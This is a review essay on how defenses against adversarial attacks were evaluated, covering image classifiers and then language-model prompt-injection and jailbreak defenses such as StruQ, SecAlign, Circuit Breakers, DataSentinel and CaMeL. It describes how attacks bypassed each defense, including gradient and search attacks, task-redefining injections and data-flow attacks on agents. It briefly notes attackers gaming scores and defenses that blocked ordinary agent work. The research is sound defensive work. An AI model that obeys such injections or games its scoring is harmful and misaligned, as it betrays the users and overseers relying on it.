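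Logit pairing was also competitive with adversarial training on two datasets when it paired unaltered images with each other and used no attacks in training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an even simpler version that penalized large logits and also seemed to increase robustness. With hindsight, the inventors should have suspected their test when a method trained without attacks appeared to resist them. The review also notes that Kannan's team, unlike Madry's, trained on attacks aimed at particular wrong labels. This changes the problem that training solves and may help explain the weakness.

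### A narrower claim

Ensemble adversarial training is the best early example of careful work by authors with attack experience, and even they had to amend their abstract. The work began by re-evaluating a large ImageNet classifier that Kurakin had earlier trained on attacks that use a single gradient step. In Kurakin's tests, stronger attacks still beat the classifier when the attacker had its parameters, but seldom when the attacker had prepared them on another network. He concluded that the classifier should withstand black-box attackers.

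Tramèr's team, which included Kurakin, showed that this was wrong. The classifier had learned to make single-step attacks weak instead of resisting strong ones. A white-box single-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, but attacks prepared on other networks raised it to 40.8%. The white-box error rate rose to 64.8% when the researchers moved the image a small random distance before taking the gradient step, which meant that the network's gradient near the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

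Their remedy was to train partly on attacks prepared in advance on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks. They tested each defense with attacks prepared on networks kept out of training and reported its worst error rate. For their largest network, that rate was 44.4% without a defense, 34.5% with ordinary single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the new method. The network trained with the new method had an error rate of 20.2% on unaltered images.

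They acknowledged that the method gave no protection against stronger white-box attacks, and that they had not considered attackers who query the network repeatedly and learn from its answers. They also offered a theorem that bounds the error from a future attacker, provided that the attacker is not much stronger on average than those in training. An outside test also supported the claim. Their network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy against other people's black-box attacks.

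The theorem's condition was the weak point, because stronger attackers soon appeared. Kannan's team used their logit-pairing network to generate black-box attacks that cut the ensemble defense's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kurakin and Goodfellow had helped to develop both the attacks and the defense. The original abstract of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* claimed "strong robustness to black-box attacks". The amended abstract claims only "stronger robustness" and adds that more elaborate black-box attacks could reduce the models' accuracy.

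Tramèr and colleagues had limited their claim to black-box attackers, invented a new attack during the work and published the white-box failures, so it would be unfair to put their defense in the same class as distillation. They still overestimated its robustness to black-box attacks. A good threat model kept their claim modest, but they couldn't use it to predict how much stronger the next black-box attack would be.

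### Adversarial training and the open challenge

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, put adversarial training on a firmer footing. Developers had been training networks on attacks since 2014, but often on weak ones. Madry's group described training as a contest:

minimize over θ the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), where no value in δ exceeds ε

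The developer chooses the parameters θ that minimize, on average, the largest error ℓ an attacker can cause with a change δ within the limit ε. Nobody can calculate that largest error exactly, so Madry's group approximated it by running PGD on each training image.

An author who uses this method has to attack the network continually to build it. If the attack is weak, the network may learn to exploit the attack's weakness, as Kurakin's network did. Madry's group used a strong attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that the group's evaluation included every check on the list of warning signs for obfuscated gradients. Madry's group also published its trained networks and invited anyone to break them under the stated limits.

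Sharma and Chen attacked the networks in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), measuring the size of a change by adding up the changes to all the pixels instead of limiting each pixel separately. Athalye's team cited their work as evidence that the defense offers only limited protection against other kinds of change. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to use the defense, but Carlini and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of deliberately stepping outside a threat model, so by their rule the attack did not break the defense.

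Croce and Hein provide the best check within the original limits. They combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which runs without tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last uses random search and needs no gradient. An image counts as a failure for the defense if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, using the original networks where they could get them.

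The table gives some of the results. The drop is the reported accuracy under attack minus the re-tested accuracy. It equals the evaluation gap here because every wrong label counts as a successful attack.

| Defense | Images | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% | 1.12 |
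| Fast adversarial training (Kolter a co-author) | CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.85 |
| Adversarial training that avoids overfitting (Kolter a co-author) | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| Local linearization | CIFAR-10 | 52.81% | 52.84% | −0.03 |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (worse of two networks) | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
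| Kernelized manifold mapping | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% | 64.25 |

Madry's defense lost 3.00 points, but many others also lost little. Among the 25 results Croce and Hein list for CIFAR-10 with the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, Madry's drop is the tenth smallest, and the median is 4.04 points. Sixteen of the 25 lost less than 6 points, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40.

Most of the teams in the better group had no particular reputation for attacks. Croce and Hein observe that the most robust defenses were variations on Madry's adversarial training or refinements of it. That method includes a strong attack, so people who adopt it usually report a roughly accurate number. This suggests that the kind of defense is a better explanation than the author's background, although the method did not guarantee an accurate number. Bilateral adversarial training belongs to the same family,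 and its two networks lost 29 and 40 points.

A proof limits the gap much more tightly. The most robust MNIST network in the comparison had a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% against any attack within the limit. Its authors had reported 96.38% under the attacks they tried, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. No attack within the limit could lower it by more than another 0.64 points. Even if the authors' own attacks were weak, the accuracy they reported could be at most 3.06 points too high.

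The drops in the table are minimums, because nobody adapted AutoAttack to any of these defenses. AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.50% accuracy, but a longer run of the random search alone cut that to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The adaptive attack in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses had left a version of the same defense with 0.16%. A tailored attack could also increase some of the modest drops elsewhere in the comparison. A larger drop is less likely for Madry's defense than for most, because so many people had already tried to break it.

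### Famous names and small numbers

A defense with Goodfellow's name on it gets attention. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, drew two separate re-evaluations within seven months. An equally weak defense from an obscure team could go untested and remain unbroken in the literature. A list of notorious failures therefore makes former attack researchers look worse than they were. The survival of Madry's defense is also stronger evidence of robustness than the survival of a defense that nobody tried to attack.

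The two broad comparisons reduce this problem. Athalye and colleagues took nearly all the relevant papers from one conference, so they would have tested thermometer encoding regardless of who wrote it. Croce and Hein considered a wider range of papers but had to leave out several defenses because their authors never replied or could not supply a network or code. Those defenses may well have been weaker than average. If so, the nine large drops out of 25 understate how common bad evaluations were.

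Most image defenses failed at the time, and teams with attack experience showed no sign of an advantage. Even with a generous count that treats ensemble adversarial training as a success, three of the four teams' defenses failed (75%), about the same rate as in the ICLR study, where seven of nine failed (78%).

A large advantage could easily go undetected in only four cases, though. If attack-experienced teams failed half as often as the ICLR teams, or 39% of the time, there would still be about a 17% chance of three or more failures in four independent cases. These cases are not independent, because Goodfellow worked on three of the four defenses, and Papernot and Kurakin on two each. The record therefore mostly concerns one small group of collaborators over three years.

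Papernot, Goodfellow, Kurakin and Madry later helped Carlini and others write the standard 2019 guide to evaluating defenses. Together, the four had worked on all five defenses in the first table, from distillation to Madry's adversarial training. The guide's introduction cites the attacks on distillation and logit pairing among the papers that exposed faulty evaluations. By then, several of these researchers had both invented attacks and seen others break their defenses. When members of the same community later built defenses for language models, they could learn from that history, as could anyone else who had read the guide.

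## Model-level defenses: what was claimed and what later tests found

Several researchers from the earlier work on image models later trained language models to resist attacks. David Wagner co-wrote three such defenses, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, and Chuan Guo co-wrote the last two. Andy Zou and Zico Kolter proposed Circuit Breakers. Neil Gong and Dawn Song were part of the group that developed a fifth defense, DataSentinel. Gong counts as a former attack researcher because he was the last author of a 2020 paper on defeating supposedly robust methods for training one model across many machines. Researchers later bypassed all five defenses, though readers got much better warning from some of the original papers than from others.

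### StruQ and the separation of instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection as the same flaw that once let people make free telephone calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. The telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, and engineers eventually solved the problem by giving control signals their own channel. *StruQ* proposes the same remedy for prompt injection.

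An application that uses StruQ sends the developer's request and the outside text separately. A program puts them into two slots labeled with reserved symbols, and deletes those symbols from the outside text so that an attacker cannot forge a label. The researchers fine-tuned a model to obey only the slot with the developer's request. They left at least half of the training examples unchanged. In the rest, they added an unrelated instruction to the slot with the outside text, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The model had to answer the original request and ignore the added instruction.

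In their threat model, the attacker can write anything in the data slot and knows the prompt and its format, but cannot change the prompt. They excluded jailbreaks, and they also excluded chatbots because chatbot users probably wouldn't want to label each part of a message as instruction or data. Their main test had 208 cases, in which the injected instruction told the model to print a fixed word.

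They ran hand-written attacks and two automated searches. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model writes an injection and improves it based on the target's responses. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and Kolter helped introduce in 2023, uses the target's gradients to build a string of mostly meaningless characters. GCG needs about 256,000 queries per case, compared with about 100 for TAP.

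| Attack | Llama alone | Llama with StruQ | Mistral alone | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Chen and colleagues reported the 58% in their introduction and said there that StruQ was not yet fully secure. Because the filter cannot catch every imitation of a label, they also tested imitations with typos, different capitalization or missing punctuation. These attacks succeeded against the undefended models in 61% to 93% of cases, and against StruQ in at most 1%.

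On the rubric, the StruQ paper does well for its threat model and openness, and for its scoring, because the team read every response containing the fixed word. It also earns credit for adapted attacks, although these targeted the labels and not the fine-tuning. It does worse on human attackers, because the team reused 20 injections from an earlier competition and recruited nobody to attack StruQ itself. The team measured usefulness only on short, general tasks.

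They also offered an explanation for TAP's success. StruQ was trained on injected instructions unrelated to the original request, while 68% of the injections TAP wrote against the defended models were closely related to it. A reader in 2024 therefore knew how often StruQ failed and had a good idea of which attacks were likely to work.

### SecAlign's stronger claim

StruQ's training rewards the right answer and does nothing directly about the wrong one. For an image classifier with ten labels, raising the probability of one label lowers the others. A language model can produce so many different texts that making one more likely may barely affect the answer an attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on pairs of answers, one to the user's request and one to the injected instruction, with a standard method called direct preference optimization.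 The model learns to minimize

−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here x is a request with an injection in its data, y₁ is the answer to the user, and y₂ is the answer to the attacker. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more likely relative to y₂ than it was before training. On one Llama model, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's.

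The threat model was more demanding than StruQ's because the attacker had white-box access. Chen's team ran three hand-written attacks and three automated ones, including GCG, on five models. The hand-written attacks never worked. The strongest automated attack succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ.

The SecAlign team concluded in their abstract that the defense "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks". At the end of the paper, they wrote that future attacks might evade it and that they did not regard it as a standalone solution, caveats that the abstract omits. The abstract also gives attack success rates below 10%, but the introduction gives them as "mainly" below 10%, and in one of the team's own later comparisons GCG succeeded 15% of the time on an older Llama model.

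The paper rates well on the rubric for its threat model, scoring and openness, but less well for adapted attacks. The team ran each search directly against the defended model, which is better than reusing old attack strings, but they did not redesign any search around SecAlign's training. They reported the highest success rate for any single attack, so an attacker who could try all six on each case might have succeeded more often. They also plotted GCG's progress and took its early stall as a sign of robustness. In earlier work on image models, however, a stalled gradient attack had often meant that the gradient was misleading.

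Chen's team compared SecAlign with Madry's adversarial training and acknowledged taking a shortcut. Madry's method searches for a new attack at every training step. With GCG, that would have taken thousands of GPU hours even on a small dataset, so the team trained SecAlign on simple injections they had prepared in advance.

Two groups then attacked both of Wagner's defenses. Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to them. Narisetty and colleagues report that this attack succeeded about 100% of the time against StruQ on one set of tasks and 80% to 100% of the time on another. Against SecAlign, the rates were 88% and 46%. Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, designed an attack around the models' architecture. Narisetty's team reports that it had success rates of up to 85% to 95% on unseen prompts against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

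Narisetty and colleagues describe Jia's results as far above the near-zero values originally reported. That is accurate for SecAlign but not for StruQ, whose original paper reported a GCG success rate of 58%. The tasks differ, so the exact gaps would mean little, but Jia's attack was even more successful against StruQ, which was already weak, and it broke SecAlign, which had appeared safe.

In July 2025 Wagner and Guo, with Chen and Zharmagambetov, followed with *Meta SecAlign*, which applies an improved version of the recipe to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted a model that could resist injections while working as an agent. They reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the messages and files that an agent reads. AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the defense being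 tested.

### Circuit Breakers and the claim to cover every attack

Ordinary safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still draw out the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the model from producing that answer even then. A language model encodes what it is reading and writing in long lists of numbers called representations. Zou's team trained the model to scramble the representations that accompany harmful output, so that it breaks off or produces nonsense.

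Training used two sets of examples, each with its own penalty. For harmful text the penalty was max(0, cos(r₀, r)), where r₀ is the original model's representation and r the new one. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so this penalty pushes the new representation away from the old. For harmless text the penalty was the distance ‖r₀ − r‖, which preserves normal behavior. Training began with all the weight on the first penalty and ended with the two weighted equally.

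Zou and colleagues called the method highly robust against adversarial attacks and "attack-agnostic". They reasoned that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defender who blocks the representation does not need to foresee the attack. This argument assumes that training has found every internal route to a harmful answer, and only an attacker looking for another route can test that assumption.

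They tested more widely than most. They ran nine attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and several of these attacks needed white-box access. One attack altered the numbers that represent the input words inside the model, which a user can't do by typing text, and the team called it unrealistically strong. The average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

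The average makes the defense look stronger than it is, because it includes a row of results with no attack and is a poor measure of how often an attacker who picks the best method would succeed. The strongest attack on the Llama version succeeded 9.6% of the time. On the Mistral version, the average was 9.8%, but PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in plain text, succeeded 23.3% of the time. These figures are in the paper's main table. On the rubric, the paper scores well for openness and for the variety of its attacks. It scores worse for its threat model, because "attack-agnostic" doesn't rule out any attacker. It also used existing human-written jailbreaks, whereas the rubric asks for attacks by people who know the defense.

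Schwinn and Geisler (2024) responded the following month in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They made a few simple changes to the attack on the model's internal word representations, which Zou's team had thought unrealistically strong, and reached a 100% attack success rate. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, count three changes and note that they worked on both released models. Zou's team had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for their own version of the attack, so the evaluation gap is 84 to 90 percentage points under a threat model they had chosen to test.

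Schwinn and Geisler wrote that their result might not carry over easily to ordinary jailbreaks, where the attacker can only enter text.

The Circuit Breakers team had experience attacking models. Besides Zou and Kolter, it included Maksym Andriushchenko, who two months earlier had led a paper on breaking the leading safety-trained models with simple adaptive attacks. According to Derya and Sunar, that paper stressed that testing without adaptive attacks overestimates robustness. The Circuit Breakers team still published an overestimate of the same kind.

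### DataSentinel's secret key

DataSentinel uses a separate model as a decoy to detect prompt injections. Before an agent acts on outside text, this detector receives the text with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. The text is presumably harmless if the detector repeats the key. Otherwise, something in the text has probably taken control of the detector, and the system rejects the text.

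DataSentinel fine-tunes its detector through a contest somewhat like Madry's adversarial training. One side looks for injections that escape detection, and the other adjusts the detector to catch them while trying to keep false alarms low. According to Nasr and colleagues, the paper reported that almost no attacks succeeded in tests that included GCG and several attacks the DataSentinel team had adapted to the defense by hand. The paper sensibly counted an attack as successful only if it got past the detector and also made the main model perform a different task.

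DataSentinel's self-evaluation is the best of the five on adapted attacks, the rubric's most important item, but its result did not hold up when Nasr's team tested the defense. They took two of DataSentinel's own tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to make the model perform one when asked for the other. They bypassed the detector in every case, and the hijacked model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

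The successful attack redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, making the mood of the text a clue to whether it was spam. This created no obvious conflict, so the detector still returned the key. DataSentinel's training was only as good as the opponent it was trained against, which probably never produced an attack this indirect.

### Four ways to attack twelve defenses

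In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported the largest re-evaluation of language-model defenses so far. They attacked twelve defenses, with success rates above 90% for most. They had help from people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and far more computing power than most defense developers could use.

Their automated attacks all repeat a loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result and keeping the best candidates. They used the gradient attack, GCG, on only one defense because they found such methods unreliable for text. For reinforcement learning, they trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. For each test case, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts each. The search attack kept a collection of promising injections and used another model to vary them, up to 800 times per case.

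The fourth method was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr's team compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People outperformed the search mainly as a group, so an author who asks one colleague to attack a defense shouldn't expect the same coverage.

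The most damaging result for Wagner and Guo is that the search raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo to 96%, from about 2% with the fixed attacks. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 37 attempts, compared with 14 against the same Llama model without the defense. Meta SecAlign therefore gave some protection, but 37 attempts take little effort.

Nasr's team also reached 100% attack success against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, using reinforcement learning and ordinary text. The defense thus fails even against an attacker who can only type, a case that Schwinn and Geisler had left open. Against StruQ, the team succeeded in every case they tested, mostly by writing text that imitated the system operator's instructions. StruQ's threat model covers this attack, since it lets the attacker write anything in the data slot. The evaluation gap is 42 points when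 measured from StruQ's own GCG result.

Two defenses from other groups did somewhat better. PIGuard is a small classifier that screens text for injections, and the search got past it 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. PIGuard was designed to reduce false alarms, but it still blocked much ordinary work. The agent completed 74% of its tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the outside text. Without information about how MELON works, the search succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. Given the paper and the code, the search produced injections that told the model to behave differently in each run, and the success rate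 rose to 95%. The paper's title includes the word "provable", but a proof that holds only when the attacker doesn't know the method would not satisfy Kerckhoffs' principle.

### What fixed attacks had measured

AgentDojo's fixed attacks were a poor guide to how vulnerable even undefended models are. Its standard attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, while the search had a 75% success rate. A useless defense added to that model could therefore have received a perfect score against the standard attack.

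With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, some defenses barely helped even against the standard attack. That attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting, which uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. The near-zero scores in the original papers depended heavily on the choice of model and attack.

The table lists all twelve defenses. A dagger marks an earlier rate that Nasr's team measured with AgentDojo's standard attack, rather than one reported in the defense's own paper. These rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which is for Llama 3.3 70B.

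| Defense | Attack-experienced authors | Self-evaluation | Earlier ASR | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | None evident | Fixed attacks | 28%† | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | Schulhoff (borderline) | Tutorial page, no paper | 21%† | 95% |
| RPO (an optimized safety prompt) | Li | Known and automated jailbreaks | Varied by model | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Zou, Kolter, Andriushchenko | Nine attacks, some white-box | 3.8% average, 9.6% at worst | 100% |
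| StruQ | Wagner | Hand-written attacks, TAP, GCG, imitation labels | 2% or less hand-written, 58% GCG | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Wagner, Guo | Fixed benchmarks, GCG | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Company team | Model card | 15%† | 90% |
| PromptGuard | None evident | Fixed attacks | 26%† | 94% |
| PIGuard | Liu, Xiao | Fixed attacks | 0%† | 71% |
| Model Armor | Company team | Product documentation | 28%† | 90% |
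| DataSentinel | Gong | Hand-adapted attacks, GCG | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Yang | Fixed attacks | 23%† | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

Some of these researchers are included because of their earlier work on attacks. Bo Li had led work on poisoning recommendation systems, Xiaogeng Liu on generating fluent jailbreaks, Chaowei Xiao on fooling image classifiers, and Xianjun Yang on undoing a model's safety training with a little extra fine-tuning. Sander Schulhoff is a borderline case because his earlier paper collected other people's attacks in a competition and his page on prompt sandwiching is a tutorial.

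If one qualified author is enough, at least seven of the twelve teams had attack experience, or eight if Schulhoff is included. That leaves Spotlighting and three company detectors as the comparison group. The two groups built different things, and companies seldom publish their tests in the same form as academics, so differences in their numbers would reflect the detectors more than the researchers' backgrounds.

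Attack success rates don't distinguish teams with attack experience from teams without it. Attackers got past every defense in the table most of the time, and defenses from teams with attack experience had both the lowest success rate and the two rates of 100%.

Attack experience might still have made the original claims more accurate, and the evaluation gap would be the right measure of that. The table allows a rough gap for only three defenses: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers. All three teams had attack experience, so they can't be compared with teams that lacked it. Their gaps also range from 42 points for StruQ to 94 for Meta SecAlign, although Wagner and the same first author worked on both. StruQ has the smallest gap because its team published an attack that worked against it.

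Nasr's team warned against reading their numbers as a ranking. They followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, so the tasks and models differ between rows. They also chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense, and tested no defense against all four attacks.

The twelve defenses also don't give a failure rate for model-level defenses in general, because Nasr and colleagues picked them to cover a range of techniques, as Tramèr's team had done with image defenses. If the twelve had been a random sample of all published defenses, twelve failures would put the true failure rate above 78% with 95% confidence. As it is, the result shows only that failure was common among prominent defenses of several kinds.

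The scoring by Nasr's team is more trustworthy than their sample. Automated attackers sometimes learn to score well without achieving anything. For instance, when the team let the attacker choose the word that StruQ should print, it learned to repeat a word many times, which makes almost any model echo it. The team checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such tricks. For StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, another group had also found serious weaknesses in the same defense or a closely related one, using a different attack.

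### The SecAlign team returns to its own work

Outsiders carried out most of these re-evaluations, but the SecAlign team also found a serious problem with its own defense. In a 2026 revision of the Meta SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues report that SecAlign makes large models much less useful, especially as agents, although the original paper had reported almost no loss.

They traced part of the damage to the training data. SecAlign's simulated injections always came at the end of the outside text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to read a file and adjust a rent payment, and the model returns an empty reply.

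Their remedy was to put about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the text. The effect on AgentDojo was dramatic. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where both trained versions learned from answers that the model had generated itself:

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | ASR, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Injections always at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
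| Injections at the beginning or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The agent in the middle row has the best security score in the table, so an author who reported only attack success rates would have chosen it, even though it fails five out of six tasks.

The 2024 SecAlign paper had partly predicted this. Chen's team listed as a limitation that each of their usefulness tests contained only one instruction, and that they did not know how the model would behave with several legitimate ones, as agents usually have. They later filled this gap in their testing themselves. They also found that training the model on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, worked less well than training it on its own answers, with an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 7.7% instead of 1.9%.

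The revision is also presented more modestly. Its subtitle changed from "A secure foundation LLM against prompt injection attacks" in the 2025 version to "Training LLMs against prompt injection for robust agents". The team now calls the work an initial step and says it does not solve prompt injection. In the abstract, however, they still support their security claim with fixed benchmarks and GCG. SecAlign had already looked strong against GCG in 2024, and the search that broke Meta SecAlign in 2025 used no gradients.

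## What system-level designs promise and what they exclude

Every defense that Nasr's team broke relied on a trained model behaving well. In the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti's team introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". They assumed that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and tried to build the surrounding software so that this does little harm.

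### Willison's two-model pattern

CaMeL builds on an idea from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), he proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, for instance to send email. The quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and other material that a stranger might have written. An ordinary software controller passes data between them.

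Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues commands for the controller to fetch the email and store it under a label. Further commands have the quarantined model summarize the labeled text, and the controller store the summary under a second label and show it to the user. The privileged model handles only the labels, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it. Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer back to the privileged model only if the controller can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories.

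Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more awkward to use, and he worried that programmers adding features would accidentally let untrusted text through. It also treated whatever the user typed as trusted, so it could not protect someone whom an attacker had tricked into pasting hostile text.

The CaMeL team found a further flaw two years later, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, saying that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker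 has written something in them, that model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there.

The assistant would have carried out exactly the planned steps, in order. The attacker changed only a value that passed through those steps. This is a data-flow attack, and the two-model pattern had no defense against it.

### How CaMeL handles the same request

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. It sees the user's words and a description of the available tools, but none of the data. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

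```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The language is a restricted version of Python, which the team chose because language models already write Python well. The privileged model needs the form of each tool's answer specified in advance, since it can't look at an answer and adjust. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original team had to add this information to AgentDojo's tool descriptions.

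A custom interpreter then runs the program. At the second and third lines, it passes the notes to the quarantined model and prompts it for an answer of the stated type. The quarantined model can return a false address, but it can't add a line to the program. The interpreter stores the answer as a value, and the privileged model never reads it.

The interpreter also attaches tags, which the team calls capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers), as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Values inherit tags from whatever they depend on, so if other people can edit the notes, the interpreter treats the address taken from them as untrusted.

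Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a Python function that takes the requested tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the action and a reason. In Willison's simplified example, the assistant may always fetch an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user for approval.

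The policy cannot use the source of an address to distinguish Bob's real one from the attacker's, because both would come from the notes and carry the same tags. It therefore needs other information, such as the user's contact list, or the user has to look at the address and decide.

A rule about recipients is not enough either. An attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name, so that Bob receives a file of everyone's salaries. Preventing that would require a policy that checks whether Bob is allowed to read the file.

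### What the guarantee depends on

CaMeL guarantees that text injected into the data cannot cause actions beyond those the user's request called for, provided the user's input is trusted, the policies are correct and the interpreter is sound.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include the CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, define two security properties formally. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. It is "CaMeL-secure" under a given policy if the system also enforces that policy on every tool call. With an empty policy, the two properties are the same. Control-flow integrity therefore depends on the user's input and the interpreter, while the policies address an attacker who can't add a step and corrupts a value instead.

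An attacker can still use injected text to choose among paths that the plan already contains. For example, if the program emails the document unless the notes say that Bob has left the company, a stranger who edits the notes can stop the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and treats it as an attack on data flow, because the attacker adds nothing to the program.

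Each condition is harder to meet than it sounds. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, the system's standing instructions and the output of some tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an employee could fall for a phishing message and paste an attacker's text into the prompt. Willison had already raised this problem about his own design. Tallam and Miller propose screening prompts for suspicious phrases and statistical anomalies. That might catch careless attackers, but it adds a detector much like those Nasr's team got past.

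Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL evaluates a policy only when the program reaches a particular tool call. It has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually resolve every security incident it opens. If a policy forbids the last step of a long task, the agent will already have carried out the earlier ones.

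Outsiders have examined the interpreter's soundness more closely than any other condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem and that its creators called formalization a "crucial direction" for later work. The paper also describes a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't tag the marker as depending on the balance. It therefore treats the marker as public, even though the "yes" reveals that the balance is high.

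An attacker can't write the program through injected text, so the attack works only if the privileged model produces code like this in response to an ordinary request. That makes the gap harder to exploit than an opening in a text filter, but it is still an exception to the guarantee, because the privileged model can write any program the restricted language allows.

Debenedetti's team released its code. SourcePulse's catalogue entry for the release, *camel-prompt-injection*, lists warnings that the interpreter may contain bugs, may not be fully secure and is only for reproducing the research. The team therefore described what a sound interpreter would guarantee but did not promise that its own interpreter was sound.

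### What the authors left out or conceded

The CaMeL paper has a section titled "So, are prompt injections solved now?", and its answer begins, "No, prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." The concessions are specific enough for a company to see where it would still be exposed.

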